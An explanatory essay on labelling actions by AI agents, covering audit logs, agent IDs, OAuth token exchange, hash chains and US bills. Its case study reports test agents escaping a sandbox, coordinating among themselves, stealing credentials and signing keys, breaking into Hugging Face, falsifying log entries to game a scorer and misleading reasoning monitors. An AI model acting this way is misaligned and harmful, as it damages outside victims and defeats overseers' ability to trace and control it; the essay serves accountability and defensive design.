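# Should business and government systems be required to label actions taken by AI agents?

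## What it means to label an action taken by an AI agent

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that chooses and carries out steps in other computer systems with little human supervision. Businesses and public bodies use agents to pay invoices, change program code, place orders and file forms. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports that 67% of 228 IT and security professionals surveyed said their organisation used agents to automate tasks. Many agents work under an employee's login, or under an account that several programs share. The systems then record the employee or the account, so someone who reads the record later cannot tell that software made the choice.

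Labelling an action means marking it, or its record, to show that an AI agent took it. Researchers, standards bodies and legislators have proposed versions of this since about 2024, and their proposals differ more than the shared term suggests. Some concern a company's own logs, some concern what a bank or website learns about the software that connects to it, and others concern a list of agents that a government would keep. The label can be simply "AI", or a number that can be traced to a particular running copy of a program and the person who started it.

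### The basic terms

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes agents as systems that decide and act "with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals". A chatbot that only writes text for a person to read doesn't fit that description. Neither does a script that pays every approved invoice on the last day of the month, because somebody wrote its rules in advance. The distinction is less clear when an agent writes such a script and leaves it running.

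The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. Agents have no legal personhood, so any authority they have must trace back to a human or an organisation (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026, *AI Identity*). Finding that party is called attribution, and there can be several candidates, such as the employee who uses the agent, the manager who reviews its work and the company that employs them (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *Infrastructure for AI Agents*).

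An action is a step that reads or changes something in another system, such as opening a file, editing a field or sending a payment. How small a step should count as one action is an open question. Chan and colleagues think it is probably infeasible to tie single mouse clicks to an agent, and ask whether groups of actions would be a better unit. An audit trail is the time-ordered record of such steps. NIST's glossary defines an audit log as "a chronological record of system activities", which covers both who accessed a system and what they did there.

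A label on an action differs from the watermarks that some AI companies put into generated pictures and text. A watermark needs content to sit in, and an agent that changes a bank account number produces none. (Watermarks have troubles of their own: Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, note that fairly simple processing can remove or forge them.)

The most specific kind of label is an agent ID. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines an ID as a container for an identifier, which is a unique string of characters, and attributes, which are any facts worth attaching to it, such as the company running the system or the system's past incidents. Each ID belongs to an instance, which is one running copy of an AI system with its own user and history, such as one person's chat session. This matters because two instances of the same product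 can behave very differently if their users gave them different instructions or if an attacker has hijacked one of them. Similarly, a tail number identifies one particular Boeing 747, and the plane's maintenance history is recorded under that number.

A register is a list of agents, or of the companies that provide them, kept by an authority or by a body it recognises. A digital signature is a code that the sender computes from a message using a private key, which the sender keeps secret. Anyone who has the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. NIST's definition of a digital signature adds a third property, non-repudiation, which means that the signer cannot credibly deny having signed. A signature does not hide the message or provide evidence that it is true.

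### Why the record usually names someone else

Agents mostly get into business software in one of two ways. Some use an employee's password or run inside a browser where the employee has already logged in, so the server receives the same session it would if the employee were clicking. Others connect through an API, the channel by which programs exchange requests, and send an API key, a long secret string, with each request. The log then names the key's owner, so if six programs share a key, all six appear under one name. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, observes that a call an agent makes for a user often leaves the same log entry as the user's own action.

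In Baron's survey, 43% of respondents said agents act under a shared or generic service account, 31% said under a human user's identity, and 36% said under an identity belonging to the agent alone. Respondents could choose several answers. Otsuka and colleagues cite another source, which found that a lower share of organisations, 21.9%, treated agents as independent identities and that 45.6% ran them on shared API keys.

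The survey's best-known figure is 68%, which its press release, Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), gives as the share of organisations that cannot clearly tell AI agents from humans. In the survey itself, 68% is the share who could not tell the two apart "very clearly", which may well include some who can do it reasonably well. Of the same respondents, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or initiator, though only 25% agreed strongly. Both findings can be true if tracing an action means spending hours comparing chat histories with server logs. Aembit, a company that sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped to write the questions.

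People lend agents existing logins partly because doing so takes minutes, while setting up and maintaining an agent's own credentials can take days. Among survey respondents, 23% said this work takes one to three days of engineering time for a typical agent, 20% said four to ten days, and 7% said more than ten.

### One payment, logged three ways

Suppose a manufacturer uses an AI agent to keep supplier records and pay invoices. The agent works in the accounts system under the login of a clerk, J. Palmer. An email arrives, apparently from a supplier, with new bank details. The agent changes the account number on file and pays an outstanding invoice of 48,000 dollars into the new account. Three weeks later, the real supplier asks why it hasn't been paid.

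Tarleton State University's *AU-3* sets out a widely used NIST control that requires each record in an audit log to establish the type of event, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome, and the identity of any people or entities involved. For simplicity, the table combines the change and the payment in one entry.

| | As it stands | With a bare flag | With a full label |
|---|---|---|---|
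| Event | Bank details of supplier 2291 changed; $48,000 paid | Same | Same |
| Time | 3 March, 14:07 | Same | Same |
| Place | Accounts system | Same | Same |
| Source | Session under Palmer's login | Same | Same |
| Outcome | Successful | Same | Same |
| Identity | J. Palmer, clerk | J. Palmer, clerk; "AI" | Agent AP-07, under Palmer's login |
| Instance | None | None | Copy 3f91, started 3 March, 08:00 |
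| Authorised by | None | None | L. Brandt, finance manager |
| Task | None | None | Keep supplier records current; pay approved invoices |

All six required fields in the entry are filled in, so it would pass a routine check. An investigator can use it to establish what changed, when, and through whose login. The investigator would then naturally question Palmer, perhaps as a suspect. If Palmer says the agent made the change, nothing in the entry shows whether she is right.

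With the bare flag, the investigator knows that software made the change, which helps Palmer a good deal. The investigator can also find every other flagged change to a supplier's bank details that month. But the firm may run five agents, or twenty copies of one, and the flag does not show which one made the change or who gave it the work. The investigator still cannot tell which agent to switch off or which manager to ask.

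With the full label, the investigator can answer those questions. They can look up copy 3f91, suspend it and leave the others running, list the other suppliers whose details it changed, and ask Brandt whether "keep supplier records current" was ever meant to cover bank accounts. Finding out why the agent trusted the email would take a fuller activity log that preserves what the agent read and wrote. The police and the courts would have to determine who sent the email and who bears the loss. None of the three entries would have stopped the money from leaving unless the accounts system or the bank had a rule that acted on the label, such as holding any change of bank details by an agent until a person had telephoned the supplier.

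### Identification, authentication and authorisation

Booth and colleagues ask separate questions about identification, authentication and authorisation. Identification concerns who is acting, authentication concerns whether the claimed identity is true, and authorisation concerns what the actor may do.

In the unlabelled entry for the supplier payment, authentication and authorisation both succeeded, because Palmer's password was correct and her account had permission to edit supplier records, but the identification was wrong. In the fully labelled entry, the identification is right if nobody falsified the entry. However, "Agent AP-07" is only text in a field, and Chan and colleagues warn in their paper on IDs that an attacker can copy a string containing an AI system's name. With a digital signature from a key that only AP-07 holds, the investigator could check the claim.

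South points out that an agent acting for a user needs checks that the software is the agent it claims to be and that the user really did delegate limited authority to it. Some technical schemes include proof of both in a request. Even with that proof, the payment could have gone wrong in exactly the same way, because the agent was genuine and Brandt had given it the job, but it relied on a false email. Otsuka and colleagues note more generally that a credential can verify what an agent is without guaranteeing what it will do.

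### Three duties that share a name

A labeling law might require a label in internal records, a notice to the counterparty (the other party to the transaction), or an entry in a public register. American legislators proposed something close to each of these in 2026.

The Stop Rogue AI Act is closest to the internal kind of label. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) says the bill seeks national standards to identify, monitor and shut down dangerous agents inside government and corporate networks. Sabin's *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (2026) reports that its sponsors, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, proposed it after a breach at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In the payment example, such a duty would help the manufacturer's own investigator, but the bank and the supplier would learn nothing from it unless the manufacturer chose to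 show them its logs.

A label can notify the counterparty at the moment an AI agent acts. MediaPost's *Bipartisan Bill Targets AI Stealth Bots* (2026) reports that the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act would require AI-powered web crawlers, programs that visit and copy web pages, to disclose their identity and purpose to the sites they visit. Under a similar rule for payments, a bank would learn that software had sent an instruction while it could still hold the payment. This notice would not necessarily make the manufacturer's log any less misleading.

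A public register lists agents but not their individual actions. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would create a federal registry of trusted AI agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. If the supplier knew that AP-07 was involved, it could look up the agent there and perhaps find out who provides it, but it would find nothing about the 48,000 dollars.

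The duties can also work together. In their paper on infrastructure, Chan and colleagues compare agents with cars, whose licence plates and registries connect them to drivers. Anyone can read a plate, but the authorities can withhold the driver's name until someone has a good reason to ask for it. An agent could likewise show its counterparty a number, while only authorised parties could look up the principal's identity. An objection to one duty may therefore barely apply to another. Publishing which agents a manufacturer runs would give competitors and thieves information they could study, whereas an extra field in the manufacturer's own log would add little to what its staff can already see.

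### Reasons for and against a requirement

The first argument for requiring labels is that they would help people investigate harm and get redress. Chan and colleagues' paper on IDs describes an agent that runs a telephone scam through sub-agents hosted by several AI companies. If each sub-agent's ID links to its parent's, the police can trace any call back to the user who started the scam. Chan and colleagues also want a malfunctioning agent's ID to lead to someone who can shut it down, even when the agent has been causing trouble on many services at once. People may be more willing to deal with agents if they know they could find a responsible party, much as identity checks on drivers reassure passengers who book rides from strangers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds that counts of identified agents would show governments how far agents have moved into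 high-risk work. On this view, a legal duty would provide the recognition that voluntary labels lack, and an ID is of little use until other parties recognise it.

Chan and colleagues, who proposed IDs for AI agents, also raised many of the objections to them. When an agent does a person's shopping, banking and correspondence, information about the agent reveals a lot about the person, and a government or an AI company could use it for surveillance. Loss of anonymity may deter whistleblowers. Attackers can steal or imitate an ID, and an innocent user who is blamed as a result may lack the money or expertise to show that the record is wrong. A large AI company can issue IDs automatically, but people who run agents on their own computers might be shut out of services. Criminals could run agents without IDs, while the rest of the public would bear the burden of having them. People who receive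 labels may also ignore them, as some internet users ignore warnings about untrustworthy websites. Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments with IDs, and would still let agents without them use services.

### Four questions for any labelling rule

Any labelling rule, whether it is a bill, a technical standard or an older law about automated trading, has to settle four questions:

1. Who must label?
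2. What must they label?
3. Who reads the label?
4. What follows when the label is false or missing?

The duty could fall on the developer who built the agent, the deployer (the company that runs it for users), the organisation that uses it, or the service where the action takes effect. In the payment example those might be four different firms, and only the manufacturer knows that Brandt assigned the task.

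The next two questions overlap with design choices that Chan and colleagues describe in their paper on visibility: which of an agent's outputs carry an identifier, who can see it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or only shows that some agent was involved. They suggest that a rule might cover only significant actions, such as purchases, or requests for computing power above a certain amount. A $50,000 threshold would not have covered the supplier payment, and a rule about payments alone would not have covered the change of bank details that made the fraud possible.

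False and missing labels raise questions of both penalties and detection, and missing labels are harder to detect. A signature check can expose a forged agent ID, but an entry missing its label looks exactly like a record of a person's own work. An investigator who finds Palmer's name with no flag beside it can trust that she did the work herself only if some other check would have caught an agent using her login.

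## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 and how it was traced

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They got out through a previously unknown flaw in the service that supplied them with software packages, then used logins that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. For about a week, Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it but not whose they were. The case is therefore a good test of whether labels help people investigate harm.

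### From detection to a named operator

The agents reached the internet on 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's production systems from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Accounts differ on when Hugging Face noticed. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday the 13th. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on Saturday the 11th.

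When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, it had a log of more than 17,000 events. It had identified a swarm of agents, apparently built on a framework for security research, working from many short-lived machines. It did not know which model ran them, or whether that model was a commercial one with its safeguards broken or one that anyone can download. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

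OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged odd activity in its research systems, which staff traced to ExploitGym. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them. In its own investigation, it had also found the same storage account and the network name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised it was responsible. OpenAI (2026) publicly named its models on 21 July.

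The fullest outside account came on 26 August from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, working with the safety research group Redwood Research. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a makeshift message board inside the package service. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public. METR did not examine how OpenAI responded, so the evidence about the matching credentials comes mostly from OpenAI itself.

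### Finding the operator

A label identifying the actions only as "AI" would have added almost no information, because Hugging Face had already worked out from the pace and pattern of the activity that agents were behind it.

An agent ID that named the operator would have helped more, because Hugging Face could have called OpenAI on the day it noticed the intrusion, seven to nine days before the two companies compared credentials. The call would have come too late to spare Hugging Face much, since it had shut the agents out by 13 July without help. But it might have prevented a later intrusion at OpenAI. On 19 July, agents running on another of OpenAI's internal models used key material left behind by the earlier activity to regain administrator access to the package service, then took over parts of the company's research infrastructure.

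The server name that Hugging Face found served as an accidental label. It is unclear when Hugging Face found it, or whether anyone there knew whose server it was. If they had it by 17 July, when OpenAI called about its customer data, the two companies could perhaps have traced the intrusion in that conversation. A public register, such as the AI AGENT Act would create, might help a victim look up an unfamiliar identifier. But the main model here was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a register would help in cases like this only if it covered such models.

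OpenAI also had chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. On 27 June, an alert led its staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after heavy agent traffic had crashed the service, staff found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline, rebuilt it with some fixes, and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet the next day. A label would not have helped with either decision, because OpenAI already knew whose agents they were. It lacked a rule about what to do once it had identified a misbehaving agent. It has since adopted one for the most severe alerts, under which staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

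### Telling 700 agents apart

OpenAI had given many of its agents the same credential for the package service, so the credential alone could not show which agent had used it. The agents then posted stolen Hugging Face logins on the message board for other agents to use. A request made with one of those logins might have come from any of several hundred agents, but the login pointed to a user who had nothing to do with it, much as the invoice record pointed to J. Palmer.

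The agents named themselves, mostly after their assigned tasks. The one that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841. A second agent with the same task also took a name beginning with PHASEONE and became the board's chief coordinator. METR's researchers at first thought "PHASEONE" meant a stage in some project, and learned only on their third visit that it was a name.

To establish who did what, METR matched messages on the board to transcripts, which are OpenAI's records of each agent's reasoning and actions. There were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process), so METR had to have other AI agents do most of the reading. This used about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. Those agents made mistakes, and METR expects that some remain in its findings. METR also had to estimate when each action happened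 because the transcripts lacked those times, which are one of the basic fields in the NIST control on audit records.

If OpenAI's systems had labeled each message and action with an instance ID and a time, investigators could have done much of this sorting with a database search. I think the incident's strongest case for labeling is for internal labels like these.

Labelling would also have helped OpenAI find every copy it needed to stop. The company reported that it had shut down all workloads on the research model's family by 23 July, but later found one more version still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

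The "authorised by" field of a full label would often have named another agent, which had no authority to give. Agents on the board assigned work to one another, and when METR sampled 30 of them, 9 had received assignments that traced back to the coordinator. Responsibility would still fall on OpenAI as the operator, and the consequences are a legal matter. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the security writer Schneier (2026) asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the main US law against computer intrusion. Hugging Face's chief executive saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

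Labels would not have explained the agents' motive either. Hugging Face inferred that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted clues about how the test was scored, so they could cheat on tasks they believed were impossible.

### Notifying the victims

In an update of 28 July, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had also entered four accounts on four services other than Hugging Face, using logins they found exposed online. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two. The activity would have looked to those services like a customer logging in.

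If each request had carried a genuine agent ID, Hugging Face could have shared the ID with the other services, which could have searched their own logs for it and warned the account holders. Instead, those services depended on OpenAI to search its records and notify them. Hugging Face's own reconstruction also depended on luck. According to the company's summary, which Schneier quotes, it recovered the agents' logs from an outside machine the agents had hijacked and used them to reconstruct about 17,600 actions, which it could then compare with its own platform's logs.

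### Labels that an agent can drop or forge

Each of these benefits depends on a genuine label reaching Hugging Face, which seems unlikely. The agents were already using other people's logins as their own, so there is little reason to expect they would have added an accurate ID. One of them used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, and gave it an inaccurate description that sounded harmless.

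An agent would find the label harder to avoid if its operator attached it, for example by marking every request that leaves the company's network. But OpenAI's agents left by a route OpenAI did not know existed, then worked through a hijacked machine elsewhere, which would probably have sent its own requests without the label. Hugging Face's investigation did find the OpenAI server name, so such marks can sometimes survive.

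Digital signatures have a similar weakness. The agents stole the key that the package service used to sign its access passes, then issued themselves administrator passes that the service accepted. They did much the same with signing material from Hugging Face. The signature checks worked as designed, but the agents had the key. A scheme of signed agent IDs would have to keep its keys where the agents cannot reach them.

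That leaves the operator's own logs, which an agent cannot choose to withhold. Most of what investigators know about individual agents in this case comes from OpenAI's transcripts. The Stop Rogue AI Act's standards for monitoring agents inside company networks are aimed at such records.

METR found that agents had falsified log entries in about 7% of the transcripts, making the record show one command while a different one ran. In one trial, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to return "SPOOFTEST". The cases METR found were small, obvious experiments aimed at the test's automated scorer rather than at human investigators. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless those logs differ from the ones METR received. Either way, a log is better evidence if the agent can't control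 the system that writes it.

Someone also has to read the logs in time. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it now runs on agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But it made that estimate in hindsight, when it already knew what kind of behaviour to look for.

### Four intrusions that Anthropic found in its own records

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Anthropic's Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. The company found the cases on 24 July and sent notices on 27 July. Neither of the two victims it had managed to reach had noticed anything. In its September assessment, Anthropic added a fourth case, from January, which its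 first search had missed.

In all four tests, the model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it before PyPI's security systems removed it about an hour later.

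A labelling rule would have been more likely to work here than in the Hugging Face case. Each run involved a single agent, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, so a label attached automatically might well have stayed on. PyPI could then have contacted Anthropic the same day. But the rule would have had to cover agents thought to have no internet access, as Anthropic thought these were. It would also have had to specify whether Anthropic or the outside firm that built the test environment should attach the label. The victims who overlooked an intrusion might also have overlooked a label in the same logs, unless their systems raised an alarm when one appeared.

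An operator can also misread good records. When Anthropic tried out new monitors that read a model's reasoning, the monitors missed the PyPI case because Mythos 5's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led them to treat the harm as not real.

### A test by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Institute had given the model internet access deliberately, not through a misconfiguration. It could therefore, in principle, have attached an ID to all of the agent's traffic, which would have let anyone who received that traffic trace it to the test.

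This kind of label could also help people whom an agent tries to deceive. Suppose an agent opens several accounts on a software hosting site and uses them to press a project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to take its code. The accounts would look like several people who want the same change. The pressure would largely disappear if the maintainer could see that the accounts shared an instance ID, but the site would have to link the ID to the accounts and display it.

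A rule that relied on the agent to disclose that it is an AI would probably fail in such a case, because the scheme works only if the maintainer believes the accounts belong to different people.

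## Audit trails inside organisations: the NIST project and the Stop Rogue AI Act

Investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion struggled to tell one agent from another, partly because OpenAI had given many of them the same credential. An organisation can avoid that problem by giving each agent its own account and recording who authorised it each time it acts. Most of the necessary software already exists. In February 2026 NIST proposed a project to show companies how to use it, and in September two members of Congress introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have NIST write national standards for keeping track of agents.

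### How a token can identify both the person and the agent

Much business software already uses OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for a user without holding the user's password. Once the user agrees, a login server gives the program a token, which the program sends with each request. The token is often a short signed file of "claims", such as the user's name and when the token expires. Booth and colleagues list OAuth among the standards that NIST's project would consider. They note that the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting AI models to tools and data, already relies on OAuth.

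Ordinary OAuth identifies the program a company registered, which may run many agents. Sharif (2026) points out in *Agent Identity Framework* that the audit trail then shows the program but not which copy of the agent acted, and that revoking access cuts off the whole program. Sharif works for a security company and wrote the paper as a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone may submit such a draft, and it has no formal standing.

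An extension called token exchange, which the IETF published in 2020 as RFC 8693, fills part of the gap. A program hands in one token and receives another, and the new one can include an "actor" claim that identifies whoever is using it, separately from the person they are acting for. In the supplier payment, it could work like this:

1. The manufacturer's IT staff open an account for the agent AP-07 and list L. Brandt, the finance manager, as its owner. When copy 3f91 starts at 08:00, the login server issues it a key of its own.
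2. Brandt logs in and approves the task, which is to keep supplier records current and pay approved invoices.
3. At 14:05, copy 3f91 sends the login server proof of Brandt's approval and proof of its own identity. The server returns a token that expires in ten minutes.
4. The copy presents the token to the accounts system, which checks the signature, the expiry time and the permissions, then changes the bank details.
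5. The accounts system writes both names into the audit trail.

A simplified version of the token would look like this:

```
{
  "iss":   "login server",
  "sub":   "L. Brandt",
  "act":   { "sub": "AP-07, copy 3f91" },
  "aud":   "accounts system",
  "scope": "edit supplier records; pay approved invoices",
  "exp":   "3 March, 14:15"
}
```

Here "iss" is the issuer, "sub" is the subject (the person with the authority), and "act" is the actor. The "aud" claim is the audience, the only system that should accept the token.

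Suppose AP-07 leaves the payment to a sub-agent, PAY-02. PAY-02 exchanges AP-07's token for a new one that allows it only to pay invoices. If PAY-02 used AP-07's token directly, the accounts system would record AP-07 as the payer. In the new token, the actor claim identifies PAY-02, and a second actor claim nested inside it identifies AP-07. The accounts system can then log the two steps as follows.

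| | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 14:07:12 | 3 March, 14:07:40 |
| Event | Bank details of supplier 2291 changed | $48,000 paid to supplier 2291 |
| On behalf of | L. Brandt | L. Brandt |
| Acting agent | AP-07, copy 3f91 | PAY-02, copy 88c4 |
| Earlier agent | None | AP-07, copy 3f91 |
| Permission | Edit supplier records | Pay approved invoices |
| Token number | T-5521 | T-5522 |

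J. Palmer, the clerk whose login the agent used in the original version, no longer appears. An investigator can trace the missing money to Brandt in two steps.

The permissions might even have prevented the loss. If the accounts system had a separate permission for editing bank details and Brandt had not granted it, the system would have refused the change. But someone has to anticipate the need for that restriction. Booth and colleagues ask how a company can limit an agent to the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will need, and Sharif raises much the same problem with OAuth's fixed permissions. If a firm sets permissions too tightly, the agent will keep stopping, and a busy manager may well respond by granting it every permission.

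The actor claim in token exchange is optional. The standard also allows a form of exchange called impersonation, in which the new token identifies only the user, so the log would show Brandt acting alone, the same problem as in Palmer's case. A rule that required companies to use token exchange would therefore achieve little unless it also required the actor claim and made the receiving system log it.

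The standard also tells receiving systems to ignore earlier agents in the chain when deciding whether to allow a request. If the manufacturer suspended AP-07 at 14:07:30, the accounts system could still accept PAY-02's token ten seconds later, unless the login server had cancelled the token.

Attackers can also steal tokens. The simplest kind works for whoever holds it, which is one reason for the ten-minute limit. A short expiry does not stop an attacker who steals the login server's signing key and uses it to issue new tokens, as OpenAI's agents did with the package service. NIST (2026) finalised guidelines in September on protecting tokens from attackers.

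Engineers have not settled on a single design for agents. Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, reviews three of the proposals, two of which are called AAuth but come from separate teams. Dick Hardt's AAuth has gone to the OpenID Foundation as an input to its work, while Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's would extend OAuth. The third, AIMS, comes from an IETF working group on identity for software. A legislature that required one of these now could easily pick one that nobody ends up using. This is a fair argument for a law that sets the goal and leaves the method to a standards body.

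### Hash chains and their limits

An administrator with access to the log could replace "AP-07" with "J. Palmer" in a few seconds. Hash-chaining makes that kind of edit detectable. A hash is a code of fixed length that a computer calculates from a piece of data. The widely used SHA-256 method gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, and changing one letter of the data produces a completely different code. In a chained log, the hash of each entry covers both the entry's own content and the hash of the entry before it:

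hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here H is the hash method and hₙ is the hash of entry n. The next table applies this to the supplier payment, with invented hashes cut to four characters.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 08:00, copy 3f91 of AP-07 starts | None | 4c1e |
| 2 | 14:07:12, AP-07 changes bank details | 4c1e | b71c |
| 3 | 14:07:40, PAY-02 pays $48,000 | b71c | 90fd |

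If someone puts Palmer's name into entry 2, the hash of that entry changes, say to e20a. Entry 3 still contains b71c, so an auditor who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch. The forger could look for a false entry with the same hash as the real one, but with SHA-256 this would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts, far more than all the world's computers could make.

Recalculating entry 3 and everything after it is much easier. A forger who controls the whole log can do this in moments, and the resulting chain will pass every check. The firm therefore has to store the latest hash somewhere the forger cannot reach. If it sends one to an outside auditor every hour, a chain that someone rewrites at 16:00 will not match the hash the auditor received at 15:00. The forger can still rewrite or delete the newest entries before the firm sends their hash. If another system signs each entry with a key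 the forger lacks, rewriting becomes harder, but deletion does not.

*AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026), another individual draft by a company author, applies the method to agents. Each signed record contains the hash of the same agent's previous record, so an auditor can follow the chain back to the document that created the agent. Every request must identify both the agent and its owner, because an investigator needs to know what acted and who is responsible. Hood would treat any break in the chain as evidence of forgery or omission. A record can also be omitted because a server crashed before saving it, so an investigator would want to rule out a crash before accusing anyone.

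A chain can show that nobody has altered an entry since it joined the log, but not that the entry was true. If the login server had mixed up two agents at 08:00, entry 1 would be wrong and the chain would preserve the mistake. The chain also cannot reveal an action that nobody logged, because the next entry links to the last one that exists.

Sharif tries to deal with this by separating claims from evidence. An agent's report that it ran a database query successfully is only a claim. A signed hash of the exact request and response, made at the time and linked to the previous record, counts as evidence. The distinction is useful, but it matters a great deal who makes the record. In the Hugging Face case, some agents falsified log entries as they worked, and hashing a false entry would only have preserved it. The accounts system's record of a change of bank details is more reliable than the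 agent's, because the accounts system carried out the change and has no task to complete.

### What NIST proposed

Booth and colleagues' concept paper was open for comment from 5 February to 2 April 2026. It proposes a demonstration at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, where NIST builds sample security systems from commercial products. The demonstration would produce a voluntary practice guide for companies.

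The paper consists largely of questions. The questions on identification cover which facts about an agent are essential, whether its identity should be fixed or last only for a task, and whether that identity should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. The supplier example uses both a lasting name, AP-07, and a temporary number, 3f91. That seems sensible for most companies, because an investigator needs the temporary number to isolate one copy and a manager reviewing a year of payments needs the lasting name.

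On auditing, the paper asks how agents can log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable way, and how to tie those actions to a human's authorisation so that nobody can credibly deny them. This second aim, non-repudiation, is hard to achieve. Brandt's signed approval proves that she told AP-07 to keep supplier records current, but not that she agreed to a new account number for supplier 2291. To prove that, the firm would have to ask her about each change, and asking about all of them would remove most of the benefit of having an agent. Asking only about bank details might be a reasonable compromise. Logging intent is also doubtful, because the entry would be the agent's own explanation, which may be wrong.

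The project would cover only agents inside an enterprise, where the organisation has more control over them and can see more of what they do. It would exclude external agents from untrusted sources, though Booth and colleagues say later phases could deal with public-facing agents and individuals' agents. The three suggested uses are office work, security operations and software development.

There is a good case for starting inside organisations, where one organisation can impose a rule on every agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems governed by one organisation from those shared by several and those on the open internet. In the last two kinds, the available controls depend increasingly on agreements and infrastructure that no single organisation controls.

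But the boundary excludes many of the cases where people want labels. The manufacturer's bank would gain nothing from the project, and Hugging Face was dealing with the kind of untrusted external agent that the paper does not cover.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the programme note for a conference talk on 10 November by one of the paper's authors. The note still described the demonstration as planned. Two of the paper's other authors have written for NIST's website. In August, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued for a strong identity foundation for agents, and in October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) discussed how organisations should design the systems that manage those identities.

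### The Stop Rogue AI Act

The Stop Rogue AI Act would legally require NIST to do this kind of work by a deadline. Sabin (2026), in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, wrote on 3 September that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler were introducing the bill that day, but the sponsor's release, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026), gives the date as Wednesday 9 September. The later date is probably right, since Sabin had an advance look at the bill and the sponsor's office was announcing the introduction after the fact.

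NIST would have a year from enactment to publish standards. According to the sponsor's release, these would guide organisations on how to:

- keep a continuous inventory of every agent on their systems
- verify who built and who operates each agent, without relying on the vendor's word
- monitor agents as they work, including for data theft, behaviour outside approved limits, and prompt injection (hidden instructions in material that an agent reads)
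- allow, deny or revoke an agent's access at any time.

Sabin adds that the standards should cover "tamper-proof logs" of agents' actions. "Tamper-evident" would be more accurate for a hash chain, which reveals an edit without preventing it.

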